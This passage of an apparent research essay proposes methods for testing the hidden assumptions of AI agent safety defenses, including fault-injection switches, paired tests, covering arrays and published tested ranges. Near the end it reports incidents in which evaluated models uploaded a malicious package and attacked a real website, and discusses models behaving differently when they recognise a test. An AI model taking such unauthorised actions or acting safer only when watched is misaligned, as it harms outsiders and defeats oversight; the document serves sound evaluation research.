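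Engineers could also record the model's answers and replay them while changing the timing of messages. This would test the surrounding software only until a timing change alters what the model reads, because the recorded answers were responses to the original input.

The remaining option is to repeat each test many times. If a delay makes an agent fail in 1 percent of runs, an evaluator needs about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Showing that the delay caused the failure takes more runs, because the agent may sometimes fail without any delay.

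The other difficulty is defining an error. Some rules for agents are as easy to check as a database's rules: the agent must spend no more than $600, make each approved payment once, and take no action after the operator stops it. Ordinary code can check these rules against a record of the agent's actions, however the agent worded its messages. *EnvOS*, which changed a clinic's location partway through a booking, already combines an injected change with a definite right answer.

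Deciding whether an agent refused a harmful request or gave an honest summary usually requires a judgment about text. Most of the changed safety labels that Kadadekar checked by hand did not reflect a real change in behavior. If a fault injection test relied on the same kind of scoring, the scorer's errors could look like effects of the fault.

Even the right response to a fault may be undefined. If a payment service does not reply, an agent that tries again may pay twice, and one that gives up may leave a bill unpaid. Database designers have had to settle these questions to state what their systems guarantee. An agent's developers would have to settle them too before a checker could count either response as a failure.

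## How a safety evaluation suite could expose assumptions early

Fault injection can miss an error when nobody thinks to test the condition that exposes it, as the RethinkDB tests showed. A safety evaluation suite could make such gaps less likely by having developers list a defense's assumptions and then deliberately breaking each one.

A safety evaluation suite could expose hidden assumptions early through the five steps below. They combine new proposals with published advice from Yang and colleagues, who reviewed evaluations of multi-agent systems, and Li and colleagues, who surveyed guarantees for cyber-physical systems.

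| Step | Published advice | New proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the assumptions | Yang and colleagues describe each defense by a five-part contract | Derive at least one testable assumption from each part |
| 2. Turn them into switches | Yang and colleagues want users to be able to change a benchmark's factors independently | Check each switch on a defense that ought to fail |
| 3. Run paired tests | Yang and colleagues change one factor and keep the definition of success | Report the loss for every assumption on the list |
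| 4. Test combinations | Software testers cover every pair of settings | Do the same for the execution conditions of AI defenses |
| 5. Publish the tested range | Li and colleagues ask for stated conditions and a structured account of uncertainty | Monitor the range in deployment |

### Listing assumptions with a defense contract

The contract has five questions about a defense, all from Yang and colleagues. The table applies them to G-Safeguard, the graph-based detector of compromised agents. The last two columns follow from how G-Safeguard works.

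| Part of the contract | Question | Answer for G-Safeguard | Assumption to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path target | Which harm must the defense stop, and by what route does it spread? | False information that agents pass on in messages | Agents do not also influence each other through shared files |
| Observation | What can the defense see? | Every agent's output, once per round | Every agent has a current output |
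| Intervention | What can it change, and when? | It cuts a flagged agent's outgoing messages before the next round | Nothing irreversible happens during a round |
| Trust boundary | What must remain trustworthy? | The list of agents and the record of their messages | No agent joins unnoticed, and the record is complete |
| Recovery | What can still be repaired if prevention fails? | Cutting messages does not correct what other agents already believe | Honest agents correct themselves once the messages stop |

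Yang and colleagues note that a defense may have to assume conditions such as synchrony, a stable topology, authenticated identities and an honest majority. They warn that changes in membership, message routing, delegation or shared state can invalidate such conditions while the system is running.

The contract was designed to compare defenses, but it also works as a checklist because several of its questions can lead to the same assumption. A developer who does not think of timing as something the defense relies on may still notice that assumption when asked what the detector sees and when it sees it.

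The contract is less helpful for a privacy method or a robustness certificate, because none of the questions points to data sampling or rounding. Developers could also go through the execution conditions, such as timing, random seeds and settings, and ask how changing each would affect the guarantee. For private training, the question about settings should lead them to the data loader, which may shuffle the records even though the privacy calculation assumes independent sampling.

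Each assumption has to be specific enough to be shown false. Li and colleagues excluded statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably" from their survey because no observation could contradict them. "The agents run normally" has the same problem. "Every agent finishes within 30 seconds of the first" is better because an engineer can make it fail and see what happens.

### Turning assumptions into switches

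A switch is a setting in the test harness that makes an assumption true or false. To test the 30-second assumption, the harness could delay one agent's output by 10, 30 or 300 seconds. To test the assumption of fixed membership, it could add an agent halfway through a run.

Few existing benchmarks make this easy. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues reviewed, 39 compared at least two conditions, but that does not mean another team could change those conditions independently or reuse them elsewhere. Some benchmarks let users add their own attacks or detectors, but their formats differ, so moving a component between benchmarks would require an adapter.

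Changing only one condition can also be hard. Yang and colleagues point out that a new architecture may alter the topology, how agents share state, and the agents' authority all at once. They advise isolating one factor where possible and otherwise reporting everything that changed with it. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of detectors, the agents' roles may have changed along with the timing, so the cause of the drop is uncertain.

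A switch may also have no effect. If the harness delays messages by one second but the agents work in one-minute rounds, the agents will still run in step. Engineers could check for this by first testing each switch on a simple defense that is sure to fail when the assumption fails. For timing, this could be a detector that flags every agent without an output in the current round. If using the switch does not change the detector's results, the engineers need to repair the switch before they can conclude anything about the real defense.

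### Assumptions in the test environment

The list should cover the harness as well as the defense. An evaluation with live web access rests on the assumption that the model will not affect outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, though the company considers the real-world impact minimal. Anthropic has now cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

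In September 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described an earlier group of incidents that involved a simpler false assumption. The evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. A harness could catch this mistake by trying to reach an outside address before each run and stopping if it succeeds.

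### Measuring the loss from each broken assumption

A paired test runs the same items twice and changes one execution condition. Suppose a detector faces the same 200 attacks with and without shared rounds:

| | Caught without rounds | Missed without rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Caught with rounds** | 130 | 30 |
| **Missed with rounds** | 10 | 30 |

The detector catches 160 of 200 attacks with rounds and 140 without them, a loss of 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points. If each run used a different set of 200 attacks, the interval would be about 2 to 18 points, because some of the difference could come from one set being harder.

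Agents' behavior varies between runs, so some results would change even under the same conditions. Evaluators can measure this variation by repeating the original run with a new random seed. If chance alone explained the changes, about as many attacks should go from caught to missed as from missed to caught. In this example, 30 attacks went from caught to missed and only 10 from missed to caught.

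Testing many switches will also produce some false alarms by chance. If a suite tests 12 changes that have no real effect, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46 percent. Evaluators should therefore repeat any test that shows a loss, using new items.

The report on each assumption should include the worst result as well as the average. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading image classifiers under several kinds of attack. Yang and colleagues also recommend reporting the system's performance on ordinary tasks separately from its security. This would expose a detector that stops every attack by flagging every agent.

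They also ask evaluators to state what an attack success rate counts. Thirteen of the 44 evaluations calculated such a rate but counted different events. Suppose an attacker targets a group of five agents in ten runs, and exactly one agent misbehaves in six runs and none in the other four. The attack success rate is 60 percent per run but only 12 percent per agent. A developer who switched from the per-run rate to the per-agent rate between tests could report a large improvement without changing the defense.

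An overall rate also doesn't show how far each attack got. An attack blocked at the first agent counts the same as one blocked after spreading through four. Yang and colleagues recommend measuring each stage when spreading matters. This would help in a paired test, because a delay might let attacks spread further without changing how many succeed in the end.

For each run, they ask for a record of the model's specification, the execution settings, the state of the environment, and the version of the verifier, the program that decides whether the attack succeeded. Someone who repeats the test later can then check whether a different result comes from the defense or from a change in one of the other parts.

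### Six conditions and 729 combinations

A defense may tolerate two changes in execution conditions separately but fail when they occur together. For example, a detector might handle late messages and new agents, but wrongly flag a new agent as compromised when its first message is late.

Suppose evaluators test a detector of compromised agents under six conditions, each at three levels. Level 0 is the setting used in the original test.

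| Condition | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Shared rounds | One agent lags behind | No shared rounds |
| Membership | Fixed | One agent leaves | One agent joins |
| Topology | Star | Chain | Random |
| Roles | Same for all agents | Two roles | A different role for each agent |
| Task | Same as in training | Similar | Very different |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |

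Six conditions with three levels each give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Changing one condition at a time takes only 13 runs, one for the original test and two for each condition. But the 15 possible pairs of conditions have nine combinations of levels each, or 135 pairs of settings in total. The 13 runs cover 75 of these and miss the 60 in which both conditions differ from the original test.

Software testers solve this problem with a covering array, a table in which each row is a run and every pair of settings appears in at least one row. Each run covers 15 pairs at once, so a small number can cover them all. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, show that 11 runs are not enough for six conditions with three levels, but 12 are. Here is one such array:

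| Run | Timing | Membership | Topology | Roles | Task | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 11 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
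| 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the detector fails only when an agent joins a system without shared rounds, it will fail in run 3. That run also changes the topology, the task and the number format, so evaluators still have to find the cause. They can repeat the run five times, each time resetting a different one of the five changed conditions to level 0. The failure will disappear only when they reset the timing or the membership.

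The covering array does not replace the 13 simpler runs. If the lack of shared rounds alone breaks the detector, runs 3, 4, 5 and 9 will all fail for that reason and reveal little about combinations. Evaluators should therefore change one condition at a time first, then exclude any level the detector cannot handle from the array. Run 1 is the same in both sets, so together they need at most 24 different settings.

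A seventh condition would require no more runs, because Colbourn and colleagues found that a 12-row array also covers seven conditions. An eighth would require at least 13 runs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains that the smallest possible size is unknown for many larger problems. Its free library has 21,964 ready-made arrays, although Grömping notes in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* that some are substantially larger than the smallest known.

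Testing pairs itself assumes that failures seldom need three or more conditions at once. SigmaZone's *covering arrays*, documentation for a commercial testing tool, cites NIST research from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two parameters caused most software failures. This pattern may not hold for agents built on language models. If a failure would be very harmful, evaluators can cover every group of three conditions instead. Colbourn and colleagues found a 42-run array that does this for eight conditions with three levels each, so 42 runs are also enough for six.

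### How many trials each setting needs

Each run in the array is a set of trials under one combination of settings. The number of trials needed depends on the smallest failure rate that matters. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, evaluators can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

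In one of Kadadekar's studies, batching caused real changes in about 0.16 percent of safety labels. To rule out a failure rate that high, evaluators need about 1,900 trials (3/0.0016) without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 3,000 in total.

The trials must also be independent. Running 19 prompts 100 times each gives 1,900 results, but they are weak evidence of how the system would respond to a twentieth prompt.

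Detecting large losses takes far fewer trials. In the paired example, 200 attacks were enough to detect a loss of 10 points, and the graph-based detectors lost more than that without shared rounds. A suite could start with about 200 items per setting and reserve the longer tests for claims about rare failures.

### Publishing the tested range

Li and colleagues give researchers four guidelines for reporting assumptions. The guidelines are for work on cyber-physical systems, so the last column of the table shows how each one might apply to AI agents.

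| Subject | Guideline | Possible use for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | State whether the guarantee depends on it, and describe the starting states it covers | Report tests with an empty memory and with one left over from earlier work |
| Sensing and perception | State limits on noise, delay and missing data, and show how results change when these limits do | State how late or incomplete the agents' messages can be |
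| Neural networks | Report measurable properties, such as calibration errors and the range of suitable inputs | Report the exact model and number format, and test a version in which only the model differs |
| Uncertainty | Name each source of randomness and the risk that is acceptable for it | Separate chance in the choice of test items from chance in operation |

For uncertainty, they suggest a standard form:

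Pr_D[ Pr_Ω[guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here D stands for the randomness in collecting the data and Ω for the randomness in operating the system. The number α is the highest acceptable failure rate in operation, and δ is the highest acceptable chance that the collected data were misleading. In the batching example, α is 0.0016 and δ is 0.05. If the true failure rate were above 0.16 percent, fewer than one in 20 tests of about 1,900 trials each would finish without a failure.

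This statement applies only to the conditions in the test, so the developer should publish those conditions next to it. For the detector, the developer would list the levels tested for each of the six conditions, the loss at each level, and any combination that failed.

AI companies could state such assumptions in their published safety frameworks, but so far they rarely do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 companies on 65 criteria. Ten scored 10 percent or less for setting out the assumptions behind their measures against loss of control, which means they barely mentioned those assumptions, if at all. Google DeepMind scored 50 percent.

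None of the 12 scored above 10 percent for setting numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. Without a target, a company can measure how much protection it loses when an assumption fails, but it has not agreed on how much loss is too much.

The grades cover only what companies promise in these documents, so a company with good internal practices can still score badly. The grades also go out of date quickly. For example, Anthropic released a new version of its framework in February 2026, after the assessment closed.

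### Monitoring the range in deployment

A published range is more useful if software compares it with actual conditions. For the detector, the software could record how many agents are active, how far apart in time they finish their tasks, and which number format each model uses. If any of these left the tested range, it could alert the operator and require a person to approve irreversible actions until someone had tested the new condition.

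Such monitoring only has to check whether conditions still match those in the test. It can do this without determining whether the defense is working, which is often hard in operation because nobody knows which agents are compromised. Some conditions are difficult to measure, however. Software can count agents exactly, but detecting when their work has become a different task is much harder, and that change damaged AcMAS most.

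Companies also need to repeat the tests as their models change. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored 10 percent or less for committing to a regular schedule of evaluations.

### Cost, missing assumptions and overfitting

The main cost of running the tests depends on the number of trials. At 10 to 24 cents per run, which is what *Trident* cost, testing 200 items at each of the 24 settings would take 4,800 runs and cost about $480 to $1,150. With 1,900 items per setting, the suite would need 45,600 runs and cost about $4,600 to $11,000. Testing all 729 combinations with 1,900 items each would take almost 1.4 million runs and cost about $140,000 to $330,000. A run with many agents would probably cost more. Building the switches would also take engineers' time, although developers of similar defenses could share the switches.

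An evaluation suite needs a switch only for assumptions that the defense's guarantee depends on and that could plausibly fail. Developers often don't know which assumptions the guarantee depends on until they test them, so a small trial of a doubtful one may be worth the money.

A more serious weakness is that the suite tests only the assumptions on the list. Two teams could estimate how many are missing by writing their lists independently. Suppose team A lists 20 assumptions, team B lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Team B has then found half of team A's assumptions. If it has also found half of all the assumptions, the total is about 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because both teams will tend to notice the same obvious assumptions and overlook the same obscure ones.

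Developers may also tune a defense to the switches. A detector trained with delays of 10, 30 and 300 seconds might pass at those values and fail at 100. Talluri's review of nine sources found a similar problem with fixed sets of attacks, since new attacks can change which defenses rank highest. Evaluators could draw the delays at random from a realistic range and keep some conditions secret until the test. Random delays give a fair picture of an ordinary network, but they are less reassuring if an attacker can control the delay and look for gaps between the tested values.

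### Models that recognize tests

A language model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked, in all three scenarios, that it seemed to be under evaluation. The company expected that the model also recognized the tests in many other cases without saying so, according to its system card, as quoted by Willison.

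Claude Opus 4.6 generally followed safety expectations more closely when it suspected it was being tested, but Anthropic called the effect "moderate", according to a 2026 report by Upstox, an Indian brokerage with its own news site. Anthropic concluded that the effect did not prevent the company from finding important problems in the model, partly because it also used interpretability tools and observed the model in pilot deployments.

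It can be hard to tell what a model believed, even after the event. When AI agents took real actions on the internet during UK AI Security Institute tests, the institute's researchers did not know to what extent the agent involved had thought it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Recognizing a test can change how an agent behaves, but it doesn't affect a robustness certificate or a privacy calculation, because neither depends on a language model's behavior. A paired test removes the effect of recognition only if the model is equally suspicious in both runs, and changing a condition between runs can make it more suspicious in one. For example, an agent might take the sudden disappearance of a colleague as a sign of a test and become more careful, which would hide part of the loss in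 safety. Evaluators can compare how often the model mentions a test in each run, but this misses any suspicion the model doesn't mention.

A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog suggests that evaluators should weigh a test result partly by whether a similar setup could arise in real use. Tests that change execution conditions do well by this standard, because messages arrive late and programs crash in ordinary operation. Evaluators could copy the delays from a working system's logs, which would make the tests harder to recognize as tests.

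Evaluators could also use the logs to compare real runs in which messages happened to arrive late with runs in which they arrived on time. The model would then have no test to recognize. But the runs might differ in other ways, since messages are often late when the system is unusually busy, and a busy system may also be doing harder work.
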